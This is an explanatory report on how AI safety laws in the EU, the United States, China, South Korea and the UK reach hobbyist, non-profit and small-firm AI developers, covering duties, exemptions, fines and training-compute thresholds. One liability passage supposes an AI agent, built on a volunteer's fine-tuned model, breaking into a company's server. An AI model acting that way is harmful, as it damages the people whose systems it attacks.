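# How independent AI developers respond to AI safety laws, and how far they are likely to comply

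## Who are independent AI developers, and what counts as complying?

Independent AI developers are individuals, volunteer groups, non-profit laboratories and small firms that build, modify or publish AI models outside the large laboratories. Most of them modify a model that someone else has released and upload the result to a website where anyone can download it, usually for free. The largest such website is Hugging Face. In September 2026, the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

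Safety laws began to apply to this work only recently. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2025, and its rules on labelling AI-generated content since August 2026. American statutes and bills mostly concern developers of the largest models, but the European rules can cover even a volunteer with one graphics card. This poses a problem for regulators, because a developer cannot take back a model once a few thousand people have downloaded it.

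### Weights, fine-tuning and licences

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a program repeatedly feeds it examples, measures how far its output is from the wanted output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Anyone with the file of trained weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking permission.

Several laws decide whom they cover by the amount of computing used to train a model. This is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total grows with the number of weights in the model and the amount of training data. The AI Act's heaviest duties on general-purpose models start at 10^25 FLOP, while American statutes usually set the threshold at 10^26. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP took a thousandth of the computing of one trained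 with 10^26.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does. It costs little compared with the original training. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of retraining a general language model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. Hobbyists often spend even less by training an adapter (known as a LoRA), a small add-on file that leaves the original weights unchanged. Others quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer digits so that a large model fits on a home computer. Modifications can also remove a model's safety guardrails, which Nobel and colleagues estimate costs less than $200.

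An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, even if its maker releases nothing else. An open-source model also comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Meta's Llama models are the usual example of the difference. The licence for Llama 3.2 excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and listed forbidden purposes. According to Nobel and colleagues, these restrictions are enough to make "open source" the wrong name for it.

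Sources disagree about what "open source" requires beyond a licence. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that weights alone do not let people study or modify a system properly, and the Initiative's definition also requires code and detailed information about the training data. The AI Act's definition, as quoted in Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024), depends on a licence that lets users "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the model. A developer who keeps the training data private can therefore fail the Initiative's test but still qualify for the Act's open-source exemption from some duties. This difference affects a growing share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and under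 40% in 2025.

By convention, developers who publish a model on Hugging Face attach a model card, a page that describes what the model does, how they trained it and where it fails, but many skip it. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found a card in 66.4% of model repositories, but they checked only that the file existed, so an empty card would count. Earlier research summarised in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models have better cards than the 1,000 least-downloaded.

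Developers declare licences less consistently. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study in which only 37.8% of models had a machine-readable licence. Some of the others may have terms elsewhere on the page. But if a model has no licence at all, nobody has permission to do anything with it, and its maker can hardly claim an exemption for openly licensed work.

### The groups, and who falls outside them

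Most people picture independent AI developers as hobbyists. One example is Bingsu, a user account with no organisation behind it, which publishes adetailer, a small model that finds faces and hands in generated pictures so that another program can redraw them. This is not frontier research, but Longpre and colleagues found that Bingsu accounted for 5.3% of Hugging Face downloads from 2020 to 2025, more than Facebook's 4.6%. Their count excludes downloads of models more than a year old.

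Volunteers also work in groups, such as Team mradermacher, which quantises models at the public's request and posts the results. Non-profit laboratories work much more like the big companies. The best-known current example is Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which trains its own models and publishes the training data along with the weights. Ai2 is not tiny, even though it is independent; Ai2 (2026) reported in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the laboratory's storage on its platform, to nearly two petabytes.

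Among academic groups, the Swiss universities behind the language model Apertus stand out, partly because they address the AI Act in their documentation. Small companies are harder to identify, since a firm of a few people can look just like a hobby club. Unsloth, for example, is a start-up that publishes quantised models and versions ready for fine-tuning, but Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, calls it a "community account". The report ranks it third among the sources from which others derive models.

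Other developers build applications for using models that someone else trained. Comfy, for example, makes ComfyUI, a tool for generating pictures and video. Comfy also hosts repackaged copies of the models its users need, including Alibaba's video model Wan 2.1, so it is partly a publisher too.

The law mostly classifies people by role rather than by these social categories. Under the AI Act, a system is a model in working software, such as a chatbot or an image generator. A provider is anyone who develops a model or system and releases it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is a person or company that uses a system professionally. The same person can be both a provider and a deployer.

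Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba also publish weights, but they are not independent in the sense used here. Each employs lawyers, can pay for an audit and has offices where a regulator can send a letter, so each is in a different position from Bingsu when a law imposes a new duty. These companies also operate at a different scale. Hugging Face had counted 2,045 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2026 by August, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* (2026), while Fortune (2026) gives 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

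Independent developers also depend on these companies. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (Vake, Šinik and colleagues, 2025) points out that few outside large corporations have the data and hardware to train a competitive model from scratch. Most of what the community makes is therefore a modification of a model that a corporation chose to release. If Alibaba or Meta stopped releasing weights, hobbyists would keep using the old ones and slowly fall behind.

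### Three million repositories, and an unknown number of people

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected data on every public repository created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026. They counted 3,030,698 models, 1,028,533 datasets and 1,461,709 Spaces, which are applications that run in the browser.

The three million figure counts folders, and one owner can hold hundreds, so it should not be read as the number of developers. In older data from a Hugging Face leaderboard for language models, Vake and colleagues found 1,829 authors, of whom the top 200 had made about half the models. A count can also miss developers, because a research team often posts under a single member's profile. Hugging Face's spring report on open source (2026) gives 13 million users for 2025, but that includes everyone who signed up only to download something.

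Most model repositories on Hugging Face get little use. Hugging Face reports that about half the models have fewer than 200 downloads, and *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) finds that 2.24% are linked to any Space. Use is very concentrated, though perhaps less than people often claim. Hugging Face attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the top 200 models, and the Open Source Initiative repeats the claim. This looks like a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues, whose research Hugging Face's spring report draws on, give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that made the weekly top 200 at some point in five years.

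Downloads give a better idea of which developers matter. Longpre and colleagues estimate that companies' share of downloads fell from 69.2% in the period up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. Online communities had 9.6% in 2025, universities 9.2% and non-profits 5.4%. But the company figure combines start-ups with Google, and much of the independent share comes from volunteers who convert corporate models and whose accounts are then credited with the downloads. Three such intermediaries, including Comfy, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads.

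### Five responses to a rule

Dana, a hypothetical illustrator in Toronto, fine-tunes an open-weight image model on her own watercolours and uploads the weights with a model card and a licence. She also opens a Hugging Face Space where visitors can generate images from text descriptions. The AI Act covers developers outside the Union whose systems are offered to people inside it, and Hugging Face's guide explains that developers of image generators must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Open-source systems are not exempt from that duty.

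Dana can comply by switching on a watermarking tool, checking that it works, and telling visitors that the pictures are AI-generated. If the watermark comes from the Space's software and not from the model's weights, someone who downloads her model and runs it at home will still get unmarked pictures, but her own service meets the rule.

She can lobby for change by answering a consultation or signing an open letter that asks for an exemption for hobby projects. The duty still applies in the meantime, so she always combines lobbying with one of the other responses, and many people comply with rules while campaigning against them.

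Dana can lawfully withdraw by closing the Space or blocking visitors from the EU, so that the duty no longer applies to her. Stability AI retired its image models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements", according to an announcement that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote. Withdrawal can lead to displacement, where the activity moves elsewhere. If a stranger uploads Dana's weights to another site and opens a generator there, Dana has done nothing wrong.

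A developer can ignore the rule. She may well never have heard of it, or she may have read somewhere that the Act exempts open-source work and assumed that she is exempt. A developer who knows about the rule but never gets around to complying is also ignoring it, as long as she hides nothing.

Evasion requires hiding or misdescribing something. Dana would be evading the rule if she moved the Space to an anonymous account to avoid questions, or labelled it "closed to EU visitors" while leaving it open to them. An outsider who tests the Space may be unable to tell evasion from ignorance, since both produce unmarked images. But they need different remedies, because a clear warning on the upload page might be enough if Dana were unaware of the rule, but would not help if she were already hiding.

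Claiming to comply is different from complying. Dana could write in her model card that the model "complies with the EU AI Act", and might even believe it, but never switch the watermark on. She could also mark every picture without mentioning the Act anywhere. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues state that mentioning the Act does not demonstrate compliance and that failing to mention it does not imply non-compliance, so their finding that only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million cards refer to the Act cannot serve as a compliance rate.

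A compliance rate is the share of those bound by a rule who do what it requires, so calculating it requires knowing or estimating how many the rule binds. For the marking rule, that total includes Dana once, even if she owns forty repositories, and excludes a neighbour who publishes a model for sorting spam.

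## Which AI safety rules reach them?

Most independent developers are too small to fall under the laws meant to prevent catastrophes. The rules that do apply to them mostly concern labelling, training data and sexual imagery, and several have no size threshold.

### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Dana, the illustrator in Toronto, publishes both, since her weights are a model and her Space is a system.

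Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four duties, which Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, explains for a non-legal audience. Providers must:

- write technical documentation about how they trained and tested the model, with evaluation results, and keep it up to date;
- give information about the model to developers who want to build it into their own systems;
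- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from data mining;
- publish a summary of the training data, using a template from the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models.

Developers are exempt from both documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, along with basic information about its architecture and use. They must still produce the copyright policy and the data summary. The summary should be little work for Ai2, which already publishes its training data. It will be much harder for a volunteer group that scraped the web two years ago and kept such poor records that it can no longer identify the data.

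Open licensing also saves money for developers outside Europe. A non-European provider normally has to appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a general-purpose model there, but Article 54(6) waives this for openly licensed models.

But the licence must be open in the Act's sense. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit use to research, which may surprise hobbyists who consider a non-commercial licence generous. A restriction on companies with very many users, like the one in Llama 3.2's licence, also disqualifies a model. According to Osborne, developers who charge for a model or otherwise monetise it lose the exemption, although posting it in an open repository does not count as monetising it. The monetisation rule comes from a recital, which is explanatory and not binding, so it is unclear how it applies to a hobbyist who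 takes donations or sells early access.

The exemptions do not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has all four ordinary duties and must also test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Osborne cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 25 models above 10^25 FLOP in February 2025, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These three all came from well-funded companies.

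The Act sets no compute threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines suggest 10^23 FLOP of training compute, provided that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. This figure is only indicative, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. A model trained with more compute than that would not count if it was trained for one narrow job, such as playing chess, and an unusually capable model trained with less could still count. Developers who modify someone else's model face a separate, more lenient test.

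Hobbyists can also argue that the Act does not cover them, because it defines making a model available on the market as supplying it, whether paid or free, "in the course of a commercial activity". This argument is reasonable for a student who uploads a weekend project with no business behind it, but weaker for someone with a sponsorship page, a consultancy or a start-up that benefits from the publicity.

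### Marking, prohibited images and fines

The open-source exemption for AI systems covers very little. Article 2(12) excludes openly licensed systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. Osborne points out that this leaves only minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, which the Act places no obligations on anyway.

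Article 50 is therefore the part of the Act likely to apply to the most independent developers. Providers of systems that talk to people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty to mark output in a machine-readable form covers generated text, audio and video as well as images like Dana's. Tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input are exempt from this marking duty. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work.

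These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that entered into force in July, gave providers of generators already on the market that day until 2 December to add machine-readable marking.

The marking duty applies to systems, so it probably does not cover Dana's bare weights. ComfyUI is a less clear case. It looks like a covered system because it generates pictures, but it cannot generate any until the user loads a model that somebody else trained. A regulator could plausibly ask Comfy to build marking into the program, but users could remove it because the code is open.

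The Omnibus also added a prohibition to Article 5 that has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers may not offer a system that is built for this purpose or that lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The safeguard requirement matters more to honest developers, because someone who runs an ordinary image generator with no filter could break the rule if visitors can easily use it to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image.

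The exemption for openly licensed systems in Article 2(12) does not cover prohibited systems. It is less certain how the ban applies to a person who uploads only an adapter trained on an actress's face, since an adapter is a component, not a complete system. That person may well be committing an offence under national law anyway.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as tools for sorting job applicants, will also apply to some developers. These rules require risk management, data governance and a conformity assessment before release, and Osborne says they go well beyond normal open-source practice. The Omnibus postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. If a developer only publishes an open component and someone else builds it into a high-risk system, the developer does not have to give that person documentation unless the component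 is a general-purpose model.

The Act's maximum fines are enormous by a hobbyist's standards:

- Breaking an Article 5 prohibition can cost €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.
- Breaking the marking duty can cost €15 million or 3%.
- The same €15 million or 3% applies to providers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission has been able to fine since August 2026.

The maximum fine for a large company is the higher of the two figures. For small and medium-sized firms that break the marking duty or an Article 5 prohibition, it is the lower. If Dana's business turned over €40,000 a year, she could be fined at most €1,200 for unmarked images and €2,800 for a prohibited system. A sole trader therefore risks a much smaller fine than the headline figures suggest, although a regulator can also order her to take the system down.

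### Bills in the United States Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had enacted no general safety law for frontier models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law.

The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that a combined package might be ready for a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

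The bill covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the count includes later fine-tuning by the developer, a detail that could matter to anyone who modifies a very large open-weight model. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it:

- Every *frontier developer*, whatever its income, would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risks when deploying it, and to report critical safety incidents.
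- A *large frontier developer* has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, register with the Department of Commerce and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A *very large frontier developer* has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would also have to retain a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously.

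The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* puts the maximum civil penalty for breaching these duties at $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

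The bill would cover almost no independent developers. It would also be hard for officials to extend to smaller developers later, because they could raise its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. Congress would have to pass another law to cover a model trained with 10^25 operations.

Publishing model weights would not exempt a non-profit laboratory that did cross the 10^26 threshold. The bill's definitions and official summary contain no open-source exemption, and "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The bill lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. It accommodates open models in one respect, since the cybersecurity part of a developer's safety plan has to protect only weights that are not public.

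An emergency order would be much less useful against an open-weight model than against a closed one. The Secretary could stop the original developer from distributing the weights, but could not use the power against most people who had already downloaded them, because it applies only to frontier developers.

The bill's sponsors now disagree about state law. As introduced, Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would also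 expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

This dispute matters less to small developers than it might seem, because neither version of Section 9 is aimed at rules on training data or watermarks. The June discussion draft was much broader. Saxena reports that its three-year block on state laws would have covered California's training-data statute and parts of the state's watermarking statute. A hobbyist who wants Congress to remove state paperwork would therefore gain more from a revival of the June draft.

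Several rival proposals to the FRONTIER Act would also cover developers of smaller models, because they deal with liability for harm rather than model size. Trahan released a discussion draft of one, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The National Law Review explains that a developer would be liable when a system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it, and that state liability law would stay in force.

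Neither account mentions a minimum size. Suppose a stranger downloads a volunteer's fine-tuned model, connects it to some tools and leaves it running, and the agent breaks into a company's server. The company will look for someone to sue, and it may be unable to trace the stranger, but the volunteer's name is on the model card. Whether the volunteer had to answer the claim would depend on how the final text defines "developer" and whether it treats a person who modified the model differently from the company that trained it.

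The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI. It covers software that uses algorithms or machine learning to make or assist in decisions, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Even the smallest hobby project could therefore qualify. Developers could face claims for defective design or failure to warn. A business that deploys a model could ask a court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. Businesses that use models from anonymous volunteers with no money couldn't rely on this, so they would carry more of the risk themselves and might avoid those models.

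Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would treat a deployer who substantially modifies a product as its developer. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that the draft would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability. This could be a serious problem for open-source developers, because nearly every open licence provides the software "as is" and disclaims the author's responsibility for damage.

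The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many other proposals that are at an earlier stage. The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered entities to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, which is impossible for weights that other people have downloaded. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Depending on its wording, it could outlaw the common hobby of removing a model's guardrails. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

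Few of these are likely to pass soon. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau and colleagues give them 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The National Law Review notes that President Trump's administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates and that he can veto bills until January 2029.

### State laws that already apply

State laws therefore remain the main AI rules in the United States. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has argued in a proposed statement that federal law overrides some of them. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither measure is a statute. A developer who stopped complying with a state law because of the executive order would take a considerable risk.

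California's SB 53 set the pattern for laws on the largest models. It has applied since January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if they publish the weights. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Only developers above that revenue threshold face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

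New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments that brought it close to SB 53, its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They have 72 hours to report an incident and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law for large developers, SB 315. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that Section 9 of the original FRONTIER Act was meant to displace.

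A Utah bill, HB 286, would have followed the same model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, said at the panel Keith covered that he would bring it back in the coming session.

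California's AB 2013 is far more relevant to independent developers, even though it receives much less attention. Since January 2026, anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians has had to post a summary of its training data online. The summary has to cover:

- where the data came from and who owns it;
- roughly how many data points it contains, and of what kind;
- whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information;
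- whether the developer bought or licensed it;
- when the developer collected it, and whether any of it is synthetic.

The law has no revenue or computing threshold and no open-source exemption, and it applies whether or not the developer charges for the system. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it in a way that materially changes what it does. Its exemptions are for security tools, aircraft and national defence.

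Dana is almost certainly covered if Californians can use her Space. She can comply by writing a paragraph or two, because she trained on her own watercolours, but she may have little to say about the data behind the original model. The law sets no penalty of its own, so it would probably be enforced through California's general law against unfair business practices. The attorney general seems very unlikely to bring the first case against someone like Dana.

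SB 942, California's AI Transparency Act, instead has a high user threshold. As enacted, it applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Since August 2026, such a provider has had to offer a free tool for detecting its system's output, embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and give users the option of a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

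The threshold exempts nearly every hobbyist, but a popular free generator could cross it without earning any money. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the hidden disclosure, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that someone has disabled the disclosure. These duties are hard to reconcile with open-source licences, which normally let people change anything and which developers often cannot revoke.

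SB 1000, a bill from California's 2026 session, proposed removing the million-user threshold. The law would then cover Dana's Space even if it had only forty visitors a month, and Dana would have to provide a detection tool as well as a watermark. Anyone running a small generator in California should check the current definition of "covered provider" before relying on the threshold.

Some other state laws apply based on what a system is for. Texas prohibits anyone from developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the developer cannot fix. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower, notice-based law on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It takes effect in January 2027 and will mostly affect small companies that sell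 software to employers or lenders.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China regulates generative AI mainly when it is offered to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. The rules exclude research and development that does not involve a service to the public in mainland China. A developer who only publishes weights for others to download can therefore reasonably argue that she does not have to file, although the rules do not explicitly exempt open-source models.

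A small Chinese developer who wants to run a public chatbot is in a harder position. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers that build on another company's model are to use one already on file with the authorities. In practice, this favours approved domestic models such as Alibaba's Qwen over unregistered foreign models, however open their licences. Regulators can order a provider to correct a breach or suspend the service, and can have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

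China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require a visible label and hidden metadata on AI-generated content. They apply to service providers of any size and do not exempt those that use open models. A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must keep a record for at least six months.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It covers businesses that develop AI or offer AI-based products or services, including foreign businesses with users in Korea. These businesses must tell users when a product uses generative AI and label its output. Extra safety duties start at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Foreign companies need a local representative only if they are large, for example if they have more than a million daily users in Korea.

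The Korean law has no general exemption for open-source models, but a hobbyist who is not running a business would probably fall outside it. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size would matter to a small Korean start-up, but a developer in Toronto with no assets in Korea might not pay it.

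The United Kingdom has no general AI safety statute and has concentrated on criminal offences, which apply equally to individuals and companies. Its crime and policing legislation makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for generating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition of a tool includes electronic information as well as programs, so it can cover an adapter file of a few megabytes.

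The offence covers both open and closed models. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight image model for this purpose commits it, and so does someone who keeps a copy of the fine-tuned model. The developer of the original general-purpose model does not, because she neither made nor adapted it for that use. The government also provided for authorised testing, because developers who check whether their models can produce such images would otherwise risk committing a crime.

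### Duties and penalties compared

| Duty | Who owes it | Exemption | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation and information for downstream developers | Providers of general-purpose models | Openly licensed models without systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU: copyright policy and training-data summary | Providers of general-purpose models | None for open models | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
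| EU: testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | None for open models | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU: machine-readable marking of output | Providers of generative systems of any size | Standard editing tools; none for open systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower for small firms |
| EU: ban on non-consensual intimate imagery and child abuse material | Anyone offering or using a covered system | None for open systems | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower for small firms |
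| California SB 53: safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Developers above 10^26 operations; the framework only above $500 million in revenue | None for open models | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027: similar duties | Mainly frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | None for open models | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
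| California AB 2013: training-data summary | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative system for Californians | Security, aircraft and national defence | None in the statute itself |
| California SB 942, as enacted: detection tool and disclosures | Producers of generators with over one million monthly users | Smaller generators | $5,000 per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, not enacted: reports, safety plans, audits | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | None for open models | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
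| China: filing and labelling | Providers of public generative services; filing only for those that could influence opinion | Research without a public service | Suspension of the service |
| South Korea: notice and labelling | Businesses offering generative AI | None for open models | 30 million won |
| UK: offence of making, possessing or supplying tools for child abuse imagery | Anyone | Authorised testing | Five years in prison |

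## How close are independent developers to the thresholds of the strictest laws?

Training a small language model from scratch takes about a thousandth of the computing power at which the American frontier laws begin to apply. Even Marin, an unusually well-equipped non-profit project, used only about a fortieth of that amount for its largest training run, which finished in November 2026. It is unclear how long this gap will last, or whether computing power will still be a good measure of danger when it closes.

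### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Developers usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, often a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, about two to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

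A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. This is just under the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission suggests as the threshold for a general-purpose model. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still only about a sixteenth of 10^26.

If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. With 10,000 chips, it would last more than nine months. At the same rates, the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $133,000 to train.

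Real projects cost more than the rent on their chips. Arcee AI, a small American start-up, trained an open-weight model on 2,048 chips for 33 days and spent roughly $20 million, about half the venture capital it had raised, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. That is about $12 per chip-hour, compared with the $2 assumed in the $139 million estimate for a 10^26 run. Arcee used newer chips than the estimate assumes, and its total presumably includes more than rent, but a 10^26 run could easily cost several times $139 million.

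### The largest independent runs

Marin began at Stanford in 2024 and now belongs to Open Athena, a non-profit that had ten people working full-time on the project by September (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Marin's new model has 535 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. The formula counts only these active weights, so with 23 billion of them and 18 trillion tokens, the training run took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

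The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the project's computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Dial (2026) explains in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team had 768 chips and planned about 80 days of training, which works out to 4.7 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, close to the speed assumed above.

The gift matters because a non-profit can cross a compute threshold even without revenue. Marin's two previous mixture-of-experts models took only about 10^23 FLOP each, although an older model of a different design took about ten times that. If a donor gave the project twenty times as much computing as the new run used, it could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold and half the American one.

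Other groups try to do without a data centre through decentralised training, in which participants in different places pool their chips over the internet. The main difficulty is that they have to keep exchanging updates to the model over slow connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a 671-billion-parameter model over typical home connections.

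Most projects get around this by having each participant train a full copy of the model alone for a while and then send a compressed summary of the changes. Participants in Covenant-72B trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146 (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone could join without approval, and a validator program scored each contribution to keep out useless or dishonest work. Joining was still expensive because each participant needed at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

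Pluralis Research splits the model itself between participants, so each holds only one part and can join with a home graphics card. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards, trained Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days.

The table applies the formula to these runs and to two earlier ones, by the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research. It also includes the model Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. Thinking Machines is too well-funded to be a typical independent developer, but its model shows what a new company can do.

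| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (decentralised) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 times |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-1 (decentralised) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 1,700 times |
| Nous Research, Consilience (decentralised) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 350 times |
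| Covenant-72B (decentralised) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 times |
| Marin 535B (non-profit) | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 40 times |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling (start-up) | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 times |

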